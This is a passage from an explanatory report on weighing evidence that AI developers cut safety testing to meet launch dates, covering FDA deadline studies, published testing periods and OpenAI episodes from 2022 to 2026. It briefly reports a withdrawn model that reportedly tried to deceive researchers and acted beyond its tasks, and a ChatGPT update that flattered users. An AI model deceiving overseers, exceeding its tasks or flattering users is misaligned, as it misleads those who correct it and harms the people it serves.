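The denial in the worked example barely changed the odds, because the company would have issued it whether or not it was true. OpenAI's explanation of the October 2026 dismissals is weak evidence for the same reason, since a company that had retaliated would be unlikely to admit it. So are the dismissed researchers' general claims that they acted properly. Their admissions, such as Tomek Korbak's that he talked to METR, are stronger evidence.

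A stated reason can be slightly stronger evidence than a bare denial. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, consider why John Howard's government in Australia refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. The government pointed out that the United States was not taking part. We would expect a government to say this if it was worried about other countries avoiding their share of the cost. A pro-business government that simply disliked the treaty might also say it, but it could have picked another excuse, such as expensive energy. Fairfield and Charman therefore treat the statement as weak to moderate evidence that the worry was real.

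A company's denial is much stronger evidence if it would have been hard to make falsely. The invented firm might release an analysis dated 22 May in which its own specialists showed that the other 140 attacks were near-copies of the first sixty. If the investigator confirms the date and thinks such a document ten times more likely under S than under D, the odds fall from 12:1 to about 1.2:1. A firm facing a damaging accusation will usually want to publish such a document if it has one, so its silence counts against it. It counts only slightly, because the document may contain security secrets or the firm's lawyers may have advised against releasing anything.

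### Objections to the numbers

The starting odds of 1:1 were arbitrary. A reader who thinks that firms usually have good technical reasons for shortening tests might start at 1:4. With independent witnesses, this reader would still end at 3:1 in favour of the accusation. With one colleague's account, they would end at about 3:4 and think the firm probably innocent. Fairfield and Charman therefore advise authors to concentrate on the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own prior odds. Authors can also publish the results for several starting points. *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research* (Fairfield and Charman, 2018) supports this approach with similar advice from statisticians.

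The likelihood ratios are guesses too. Nobody has counted how often executives send reminders about launches when their testers are satisfied. Fairfield and Charman admit that numbers may hide the vagueness of ordinary words behind "false precision". Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, argues that the method currently introduces more bias than it corrects. An investigator who already believes the accusation can easily set every ratio a little too high, and doubling all four ratios in the worked example would multiply the final odds by sixteen.

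Ranges make the uncertainty easier to see. Suppose the investigator puts the e-mail's ratio between 2 and 6, the interviews' between 2 and 8, the denial's between 0.9 and 1, and the later delay's between 0.25 and 0.8. Multiplying all the lowest values gives odds of 0.9:1, slightly against the accusation, and multiplying all the highest gives about 38:1. Fairfield and Charman rightly object that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number, but the ranges still show that the interviews are the largest source of uncertainty. The investigator should therefore find out next who told the testers about the launch.

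The calculation can also go wrong because the investigator has left out the true explanation. Evidence may be strong against one rival explanation and nearly useless against another. In the Chilean case, officials told Fairfield that the government had considered abolishing the subsidy several times before, but had always given up because the right would resist. One rival explanation was that Chile's political institutions encouraged the parties to cooperate. Those institutions had not changed since the earlier failures, so the failures counted against this explanation by 30 decibels. Another was that the right's wealthy supporters had come to own fewer of the assets that qualified for the subsidy. The earlier failures favoured Fairfield's own explanation over this one by only 3 decibels, a ratio of 2.

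Perhaps managers at the invented firm stopped the test to avoid paying for more computing time, and would have stopped it whatever the launch date. The testers, who didn't see the budget, assumed that the launch was the reason. Suppose the investigator gives all three explanations equal starting odds and judges the evidence as a whole only twice as likely under D as under this new rival. If the interviews rest on one colleague's account, the probability of D then falls from 75 to about 55 per cent.

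As Bennett notes, users of the method never claim complete certainty, because nobody can be sure of having listed every explanation. They can add a new explanation at any time and go through the evidence again. Each piece of evidence then needs only one extra comparison. If the investigator knows how D compares with S and with the new explanation, the comparison between S and the new explanation follows.

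Few investigators will want to do this for a whole archive. Fairfield and Charman's formal analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the article in which Fairfield had first discussed that case and three others. They think the numbers are most useful when people disagree, because the numbers show what they disagree about. A reporter and the invented firm's lawyer might both accept a ratio of about 4 for the e-mail but disagree over whether the three testers got their information from the same source. They could then ask the colleague from the lunch what he saw instead of arguing about the firm's character.

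## Telling a pattern from a single episode

Even if the colleague confirms that the launch date cut this test short, that is only one decision. An accuser who alleges a pattern usually adds others, such as a rushed test in March and an overruled tester in October. These examples may all be accurate and still not show that the firm habitually puts its release dates first, because people who collect bad launches have no reason to write down the good ones. Five rushed launches would be a habit if the firm had made only six, but might happen at any busy company that had made sixty.

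The list suffers from a selection effect, meaning that the cases or witnesses we see are not typical of the whole. Employees seldom leak a memo about a test that finished on time, and few newspapers would print it. Outsiders can also easily miss a release delayed for safety, because they rarely know the planned date. American courts allow evidence of an organisation's routine practice, but judges generally want to know how often the situation arose as well as how often the organisation responded as alleged.

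### The flights missing from the Challenger comparison

On the night before the Challenger launch, managers discussing how cold might affect the O-rings compared only the seven flights with O-ring damage, which had launched at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. Four had launched at 63°F or below and three at 66°F or above, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later added the flights without damage to the comparison.

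| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

All seventeen undamaged flights were warm. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence if the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results. The table also couldn't be used to predict how the rings would behave at the much colder temperatures forecast for the morning. But a manager who had seen it would have found the engineers' worry about cold much harder to dismiss. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the analysis.

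Leaving out the good flights hid a real pattern at NASA, but the same omission can also create a false one. Suppose the invented firm cut its tests short before four launches, and customers later found serious faults in three of those models. To judge whether the short tests mattered, the investigator has to look at the firm's twenty other launches. If fifteen of those models also had serious faults, the rate is 75 per cent in both groups, and the short tests made no visible difference. If only two did, the short tests probably mattered.

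### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best statistical research on deadlines and safety is about medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to review nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, and for most others it was twelve months until 1997 and ten after that. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. But once it had missed the deadline for a particular drug, it had much less reason to hurry that review.

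In a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They checked which drugs later had problems such as withdrawal for safety reasons or a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The same agency had approved the comparison drugs under the same rules, and they included drugs without such problems, which a list of drug scandals would leave out. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14 per cent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

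The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* quotes Carpenter as admitting that "we omitted four or five of the black box warnings", though he said the FDA had missed many too. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that after he corrected the errors and added newer data, he found severe problems with 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near their deadlines and 5 per cent of 226 others.

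An odds ratio divides the odds of a problem in one group by the odds in the other. Here it is 15/85 divided by 5/95, or about 3.4, down from about 5.3 with the original percentages. The correction therefore weakened the link but did not eliminate it. The percentages represent only about thirteen drugs in one group and eleven in the other, so a handful of missing warnings made a large difference.

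Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadline, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth. They also compared the later safety records of 337 drugs, allowing for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The odds ratio for near-deadline approvals was 3.27 for new black-box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals.

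In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that this analysis left out obvious alternative explanations and used data with clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Two of the three had been among those at the FDA who criticized the 2008 article, so both sides had earlier positions to defend.

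Other researchers have also found a link, though a weaker one. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues of 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety events were about 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline. Of the 123 events, most were new warnings and only three were withdrawals. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the event rate of the others, so a quick review was not in itself a bad sign.

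Difficult applications take longer, so drugs with doubtful safety might cluster near a deadline even if nobody rushed. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this problem by looking at calendar dates instead. They found that approvals worldwide surge in December, at month-ends and before major national holidays, and that drugs approved then are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. A drug doesn't become harder to assess at the end of a month, although officials can still choose which files to finish before a holiday. The research overall supports a modest link between last-minute approval and later harm, but the large odds ratio for withdrawals in the 2012 article is much less certain.

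### A list of every release

An investigator could study an AI developer in the same way by listing every model it released, delayed or cancelled over several years. The investigator would record the same facts about each model, using rules set before anyone looks at the results.

| What to record | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Test days | Count from the day testers received a nearly final version to the day of the release decision, with separate figures for staff and outsiders |
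| Completed tests | Compare the log with the plan as it stood when testing began |
| Open objections | Count written objections that specialists in the risk had not withdrawn by the day of the decision |
| Date changes | Note every change to the planned date and the reason that managers gave at the time |
| Later problems | Count serious faults that appeared within six months of release |

The six-month limit is needed because older models have had more time to go wrong. The investigator also needs an equivalent of the FDA study's two-month window, and might call a release "rushed" if testing ended less than three days before an already announced release date.

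To limit hindsight bias, one person should record the objections without knowing what happened next, and another should record the later problems without reading the objections. Broken commitments are harder to count because the companies' frameworks contain vague wording, as Stelling and colleagues found. The investigator should allow "can't tell" as an answer and publish how often it came up.

Even a complete list may be too short to show much about harm. If AI releases went wrong as often as drugs do in Carpenter's corrected figures, a firm with ten rushed launches and twenty unhurried ones could expect one or two serious problems in the first group and one in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The investigator could combine several firms, but then differences between the firms might explain the result. It would be easier to study unfinished tests and overruled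 objections, which are probably more common than serious problems and more directly related to the accusation.

### The testing periods on record

No public dataset contains all of this. The best-known evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and one current tester called the change reckless. According to Windows Central, a source recalled that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months. If that is right, a test lasting a few days could easily miss something important.

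The testers were in a good position to know how much time they had. But the baseline for the comparison is a single model with an unusually long test, so almost any other test would look short.

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and outside testers have published. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen made only spot checks, so anyone relying on a particular entry should look up the original. These are some of the entries:

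| Model | Release | Outside testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers working with OpenAI | About 2½ months (estimate) |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
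| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks. The Financial Times could still be right, because it also described testing by OpenAI's own staff, and the time outsiders get is a poor guide to the time staff get. For GPT-4o, outsiders had over two months, but OpenAI's staff reportedly had about a week for some of the most important tests.

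Most of the periods are short by the EU's standard. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Of the models in the table released since the code was published, only GPT-5 may have met that standard, because METR received a first version four weeks before release. The table could also mislead because it leaves out every model whose testing period nobody disclosed.

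More recently, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers say they get days instead of weeks to test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out that companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Testers who want to be invited back may therefore understate the problem. On the other hand, testers who had plenty of time had little reason to complain to a reporter, so the article may overrepresent those who were rushed.

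Late safety reports are another possible sign of haste. Developers normally publish a system card or model card, which describes a model's tests and their results. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

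A late model card proves only that the developer released the model before publishing its evidence; the developer may still have run the tests. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release and that it had already tested the model for safety. An investigator should look for the dates of the tests. If the developer's own rules required a test before launch and staff ran it afterward, the developer broke its rules and the late card hid the breach.

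### Innocent reasons for shorter tests

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. If that is true, the logs should contain at least as many completed tests as before, over fewer days. The investigator can also ask the testers whether they had wanted to do anything that the software couldn't.

Automation is less helpful with dangers that nobody has tested for before. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that outside evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses, but usually lack time to design new methods, build special tools for the model or repeat failed tests. The evaluator Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release because it expected the necessary experiments to take a lot of time. Automation also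 doesn't help much if the developer restricts how often testers can use the model. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection and quickly reach its limit, so the number of days they had can overstate how much testing they did.

Small updates also justify shorter tests. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says the company generally sends outside testers only its most capable models with the largest jumps in ability. The testers had "a number of weeks" with an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they did not test the final version or, at that time, any of the smaller Flash models. Under such a policy, a developer's biggest advances should get the longest tests. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fit that expectation. The seven days for GPT-4.5 fit less well, because OpenAI described it as its largest model yet, although a larger model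 isn't necessarily more dangerous.

A long test before release also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model while outsiders are testing it. Some evaluators would rather test models during training. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, since a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. If a developer moves its safety work earlier, fewer days of testing will fall just before launch, even if the total is the same. The investigator should therefore add up the testing at every stage before concluding that the developer has cut it.

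### Delays and pauses

A fair list of OpenAI's release decisions has to include GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to launch in October 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and attempted actions beyond its tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

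This is strong evidence that a failed safety test could stop a launch at OpenAI in September 2026. The decision may have hurt the company less than at another time, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a week before the announcement. But it still gave up what Gangwar describes as an expected major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. The paused reinforcement learning run supports the same conclusion.

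The more the July attack on Hugging Face had changed OpenAI's incentives, the less these two decisions reveal about its earlier habits. Suppose that after such an attack, a firm that had always put its dates first would cancel 60 per cent of launches in which the model failed its tests, because regulators and customers were watching. A firm that had always been careful might cancel 75 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8, so a cancellation barely changes the odds that the firm used to put dates first. Without the attack, the figures might be 10 and 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.2, and a cancellation would be strong evidence that the firm had been careful. Similarly, NASA flew no shuttles for 32 months after the Challenger accident, but people don't usually take this as evidence that it had been cautious before.

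OpenAI's earlier delays are therefore more useful evidence on this point, even though the models were less important. In June 2024, OpenAI postponed a new voice mode for ChatGPT by a month. It said it was improving the model's ability to refuse certain content and preparing its infrastructure, so safety was only part of the reason. In July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, about a week before its planned release. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and could not take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it on 5 August.

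The investigator should examine the reason for a delay as carefully as the reason for a rushed launch. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of Altman's announcement, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait. A log of the extra safety tests, and any changes OpenAI made because of them, would show whether it used the time as Altman had said. OpenAI may also have delayed other releases without telling the public, and it has good reason to produce records of those delays if it wants to rebut a claim about its habits.

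The company could also test the models it released before July 2026 with the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. If several of those models do just as badly, OpenAI used to release models that it would now hold back, and the attack probably changed its standards. If they pass easily, GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse, and OpenAI's standard may not have changed. The older models are less capable, so a fault that stopped a launch in September may have been much less dangerous in 2025. The investigator would need to compare how much harm each model could have done, as well as how often it misbehaved.

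## OpenAI, 2022 to 2025: safety reviews and launch dates

Insiders have described how OpenAI handled several of its older models, beginning with GPT-4 in late 2022. The earliest accounts concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), OpenAI's joint review panel with Microsoft.

### Missed reviews in 2022 and 2023

In the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. If it is right, Altman misinformed the directors who were supposed to oversee him. But he may have mistaken pending approvals for final ones, and the account includes no evidence of a hazard in the other two features or a date that managers were trying to meet. An investigator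 would need the DSB's minutes and each feature's release date.

At about the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo made this allegation in the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft denied it but withdrew the denial days later, when its spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the newspaper that Bing had run small tests of an early version of the model without prior DSB review. Microsoft had nothing to gain by falsely admitting that its first answer was wrong, so the admission is stronger evidence than anonymous interviews. According to Hagey, Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test, and one of them heard about it from an employee in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting.

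Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, described the test to a jury in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that she accepted that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but objected that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The known safety problem was therefore a missed review rather than a danger found in the model.

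Microsoft released the model, so anyone who blames OpenAI has to show that OpenAI's managers knew about the test in time to stop it. Microsoft's motive is also uncertain. It may have been hurrying to prepare its AI version of Bing, which launched in February 2023. But we would also expect a small trial in one country from a firm that believed, as its vice president Yusuf Mehdi did, in testing products with people. An e-mail explaining why the trial could not wait for the DSB would help to decide between these explanations.

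OpenAI's directors also complained that they had not been told about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in an interview that Fortune (2024) quotes. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner has no such connection and gives a similar account. Both accounts concern the board's oversight rather than cuts to safety testing, and Toner testified that the directors were not primarily worried about ChatGPT's safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

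The most serious DSB story concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced at a developer conference on 6 November 2023. According to Futurism, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. She then asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel.

Accounts differ on whether the DSB reviewed the model. TokenFeed reports that Murati made sure it did. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If Murati is right about the conversation and the DSB did review the model, Altman tried to avoid the safety work or was careless about it, but the review still happened. If the DSB never saw the model, the release was an override of the safety process.

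Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, can't settle the question. He had included the incident, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", in a 52-page memo that he sent to three directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned him about it under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati, that he never spoke to Kwon, and that he doesn't know whether the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. He had thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but he had heard it second-hand, and he told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

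The conference gave OpenAI a fixed date for GPT-4 Turbo, so a manager worried about missing it would have had a reason to avoid a review. But Murati's reported account of what Altman told her doesn't show why he said it. An investigator could check when they spoke, since a remark made in the last week of October would fit the accusation better than one made in the summer.

### GPT-4o and the week of tests

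The evidence about the date is much better for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Its three sources stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The tests covered catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and the testers fitted them into a single week despite employees' complaints. One source said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

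The newspaper also spoke to a representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests. He said a week had been enough to complete them, but accepted that the timing had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and had agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. The team spent the preceding weeks on dry runs and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results. A company spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn’t cut corners on our safety process", but that the launch had been stressful and the company would allow more time in future.

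Both sides therefore agree that the launch date determined how quickly the safety review was done. The representative had good reason to defend his team's work, so his admission that this was "just not the best way to do it" is stronger evidence than the same remark from a critic. The promise of more time in future also suggests that OpenAI would have taken longer if the launch had been later.

The dispute is about whether OpenAI cut any of its safety testing. The representative said the team ran every test, and the three sources, as quoted, don't identify one that it skipped. Rushing can still make a test worse, since tired people make mistakes and have no time to follow up an odd result. The clearest loss was in the review, because the Safety Advisory Group had less time to disagree. To learn more, an investigator would need the original test plan, the test log, and the group's written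 advice with the time it was sent.

The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI's fallback plan was to launch something in May whatever the tests found. It could book a party without assuming that the new version would pass. The plan counts in the company's favour because it let managers reject the new model without missing the date, but it also shows how firmly they held to that date.

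The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began on 14 May, and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days over nine days without time to double-check their results. According to its sources, an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion. OpenAI's own report on the model, published in August, put persuasion just inside the "medium" band, and its rules allowed it to release a medium-risk model. So the later analysis may have changed the rating without changing the decision to release. But if the first rating was wrong because nobody had time to check it, OpenAI was lucky that the error was small.

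Before the launch, many employees expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, according to the Washington Post, but they were dismayed that the company had treated the new procedure as an afterthought. As with the test in India, the known problem was a gap in safety work, not a hazard in the model.

### The departures and the computing promise

Sutskever announced his departure the day after the GPT-4o launch. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned that week. The team studied how to control future AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was well placed to know how the company treated his team, but his statement is a judgement about culture and doesn't name a launch, test or decision. Another former employee, William Saunders, came closer to accusing OpenAI of putting release dates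 ahead of safety when he spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Saunders had resigned in February 2024, so he can't have seen the GPT-4o tests himself. He could potentially give evidence about earlier launches, but he would need to specify which ones.

Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and he had not returned to work at OpenAI since the attempt to remove Altman six months earlier. His resignation, at least, seems not to have been a judgment on GPT-4o, though people often treat both resignations that way.

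Leike made one complaint that an investigator can check, that his team had struggled to get computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team's effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to that. Managers also routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

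The promise was so vague that it was hard to break. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten months, so if it had planned to provide most of the computing power in 2027, it was not yet late. However, its refusal of small requests is hard to reconcile with a sincere plan to do that.

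The sources also disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it grew worse after Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and one said the team had been short from the beginning. If the shortage grew after the vote, the cause may have been the loss of the team's most influential supporter, or resentment. If the team was always short, OpenAI may have given research on distant dangers a low priority. Neither explanation involves a release date. Work on new products surely competed for the same chips, but nobody in Kahn's account describes managers refusing a request because a particular launch needed the capacity. The quarterly budgets and the refused requests would show where the chips went instead.

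Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep improving as each new model raised the stakes, Kahn reports. They preferred testing models under development to theoretical work on future ones. This disagreement about how to do safety research might justify giving the team less, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing equity under the exit agreements that OpenAI still used at the time.

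### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, praise bad ideas, and encourage people's anger and doubts. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, and on 2 May published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked useful but worked badly together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. The update did well on the company's automated evaluations, and users in a comparison test liked it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a release, so managers had to choose between the good test results and the testers' vague unease. They released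 the update, which the company wrote was "the wrong call".

In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found this version too eager to validate users, and had discussed the problem in a dedicated chat channel before the release. Their account makes the warning sound less vague. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery. The two accounts may both be true if the team raised its concern outside the formal test, but the chat messages would show how clearly anyone had described the problem, and who read them.

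This is the best-documented override of the period, because OpenAI itself described the decision. Managers went ahead because users seemed to prefer the new version, and according to the New York Times they cared about how often people came back. It is fair to say that OpenAI put popularity ahead of its testers' judgement, but the evidence suggests that the release date was not the reason. Showing that it was would require some sign that managers had refused to wait. OpenAI updated the model every few weeks, so holding one update back would have done it little harm.

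OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even when the metrics looked good. Investigators can check later releases against that promise.

### What the Raine lawsuit alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, squeezing months of planned safety work into a week, and that he personally overruled staff who asked for more time for experts to look for flaws by attacking the model.

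If the parents can prove all this, the case would satisfy the first three elements. It would also identify a named person who refused a specific request, which the newspaper reports do not. But the parents were never inside OpenAI, and their account of the week matches what the Washington Post had already published. Until discovery produces evidence of the request and the refusal, the complaint adds an allegation but no new witness. It also attributes the departures of senior safety researchers to the launch, which Sutskever's testimony contradicts for his own departure.

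The causal claim needs separate proof. The tests that OpenAI shortened covered catastrophic dangers, and a month of them might have revealed nothing about long conversations with a distressed teenager. The parents would have to show that the launch also displaced tests of such conversations, or that staff had asked for them. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but that doesn't show what it knew in May 2024. The flattering update of 2025 can't have contributed either, since Adam died two weeks before its release. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

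### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Safety came up repeatedly, but the jury did not have to rule on it. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, according to the Piedmont Exedra. She stopped one of Musk's experts from discussing the risk of human extinction.

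OpenAI's defence focused on Musk. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The company argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of xAI, Musk's AI firm, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Its lawyers also won the right to raise xAI's safety record at the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

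Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The answer embarrassed Musk, but a firm can be more careful than its rival and still skip a review. The answer is mainly useful to an investigator for judging Campbell's credibility. Musk's side had called her, and she was willing to say something that hurt its case, so her evidence about India deserves more trust.

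David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, added little on the facts, mainly because he was told to assume them. Molo asked him to suppose that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer, who was being paid $1,500 an hour, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

The testimony also suggests that, contrary to popular belief, the directors dismissed Altman in 2023 mainly for reasons other than safety. Tasha McCauley, another former director, spoke of resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior staff. Toner said that the board's main worries were Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors, according to Slashdot. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review said in 2024 that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace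 of development. OpenAI had commissioned that review, but former directors who had no wish to help Altman partly corroborated it. The missed DSB reviews were among their reasons for distrusting him, so the dismissal is much better evidence of a breakdown in trust than of a rushed launch.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the case ended before the jury could consider the merits. Fortune (2026) quotes the judge as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury’s finding", by which she meant the finding about time limits. Musk vowed to appeal.

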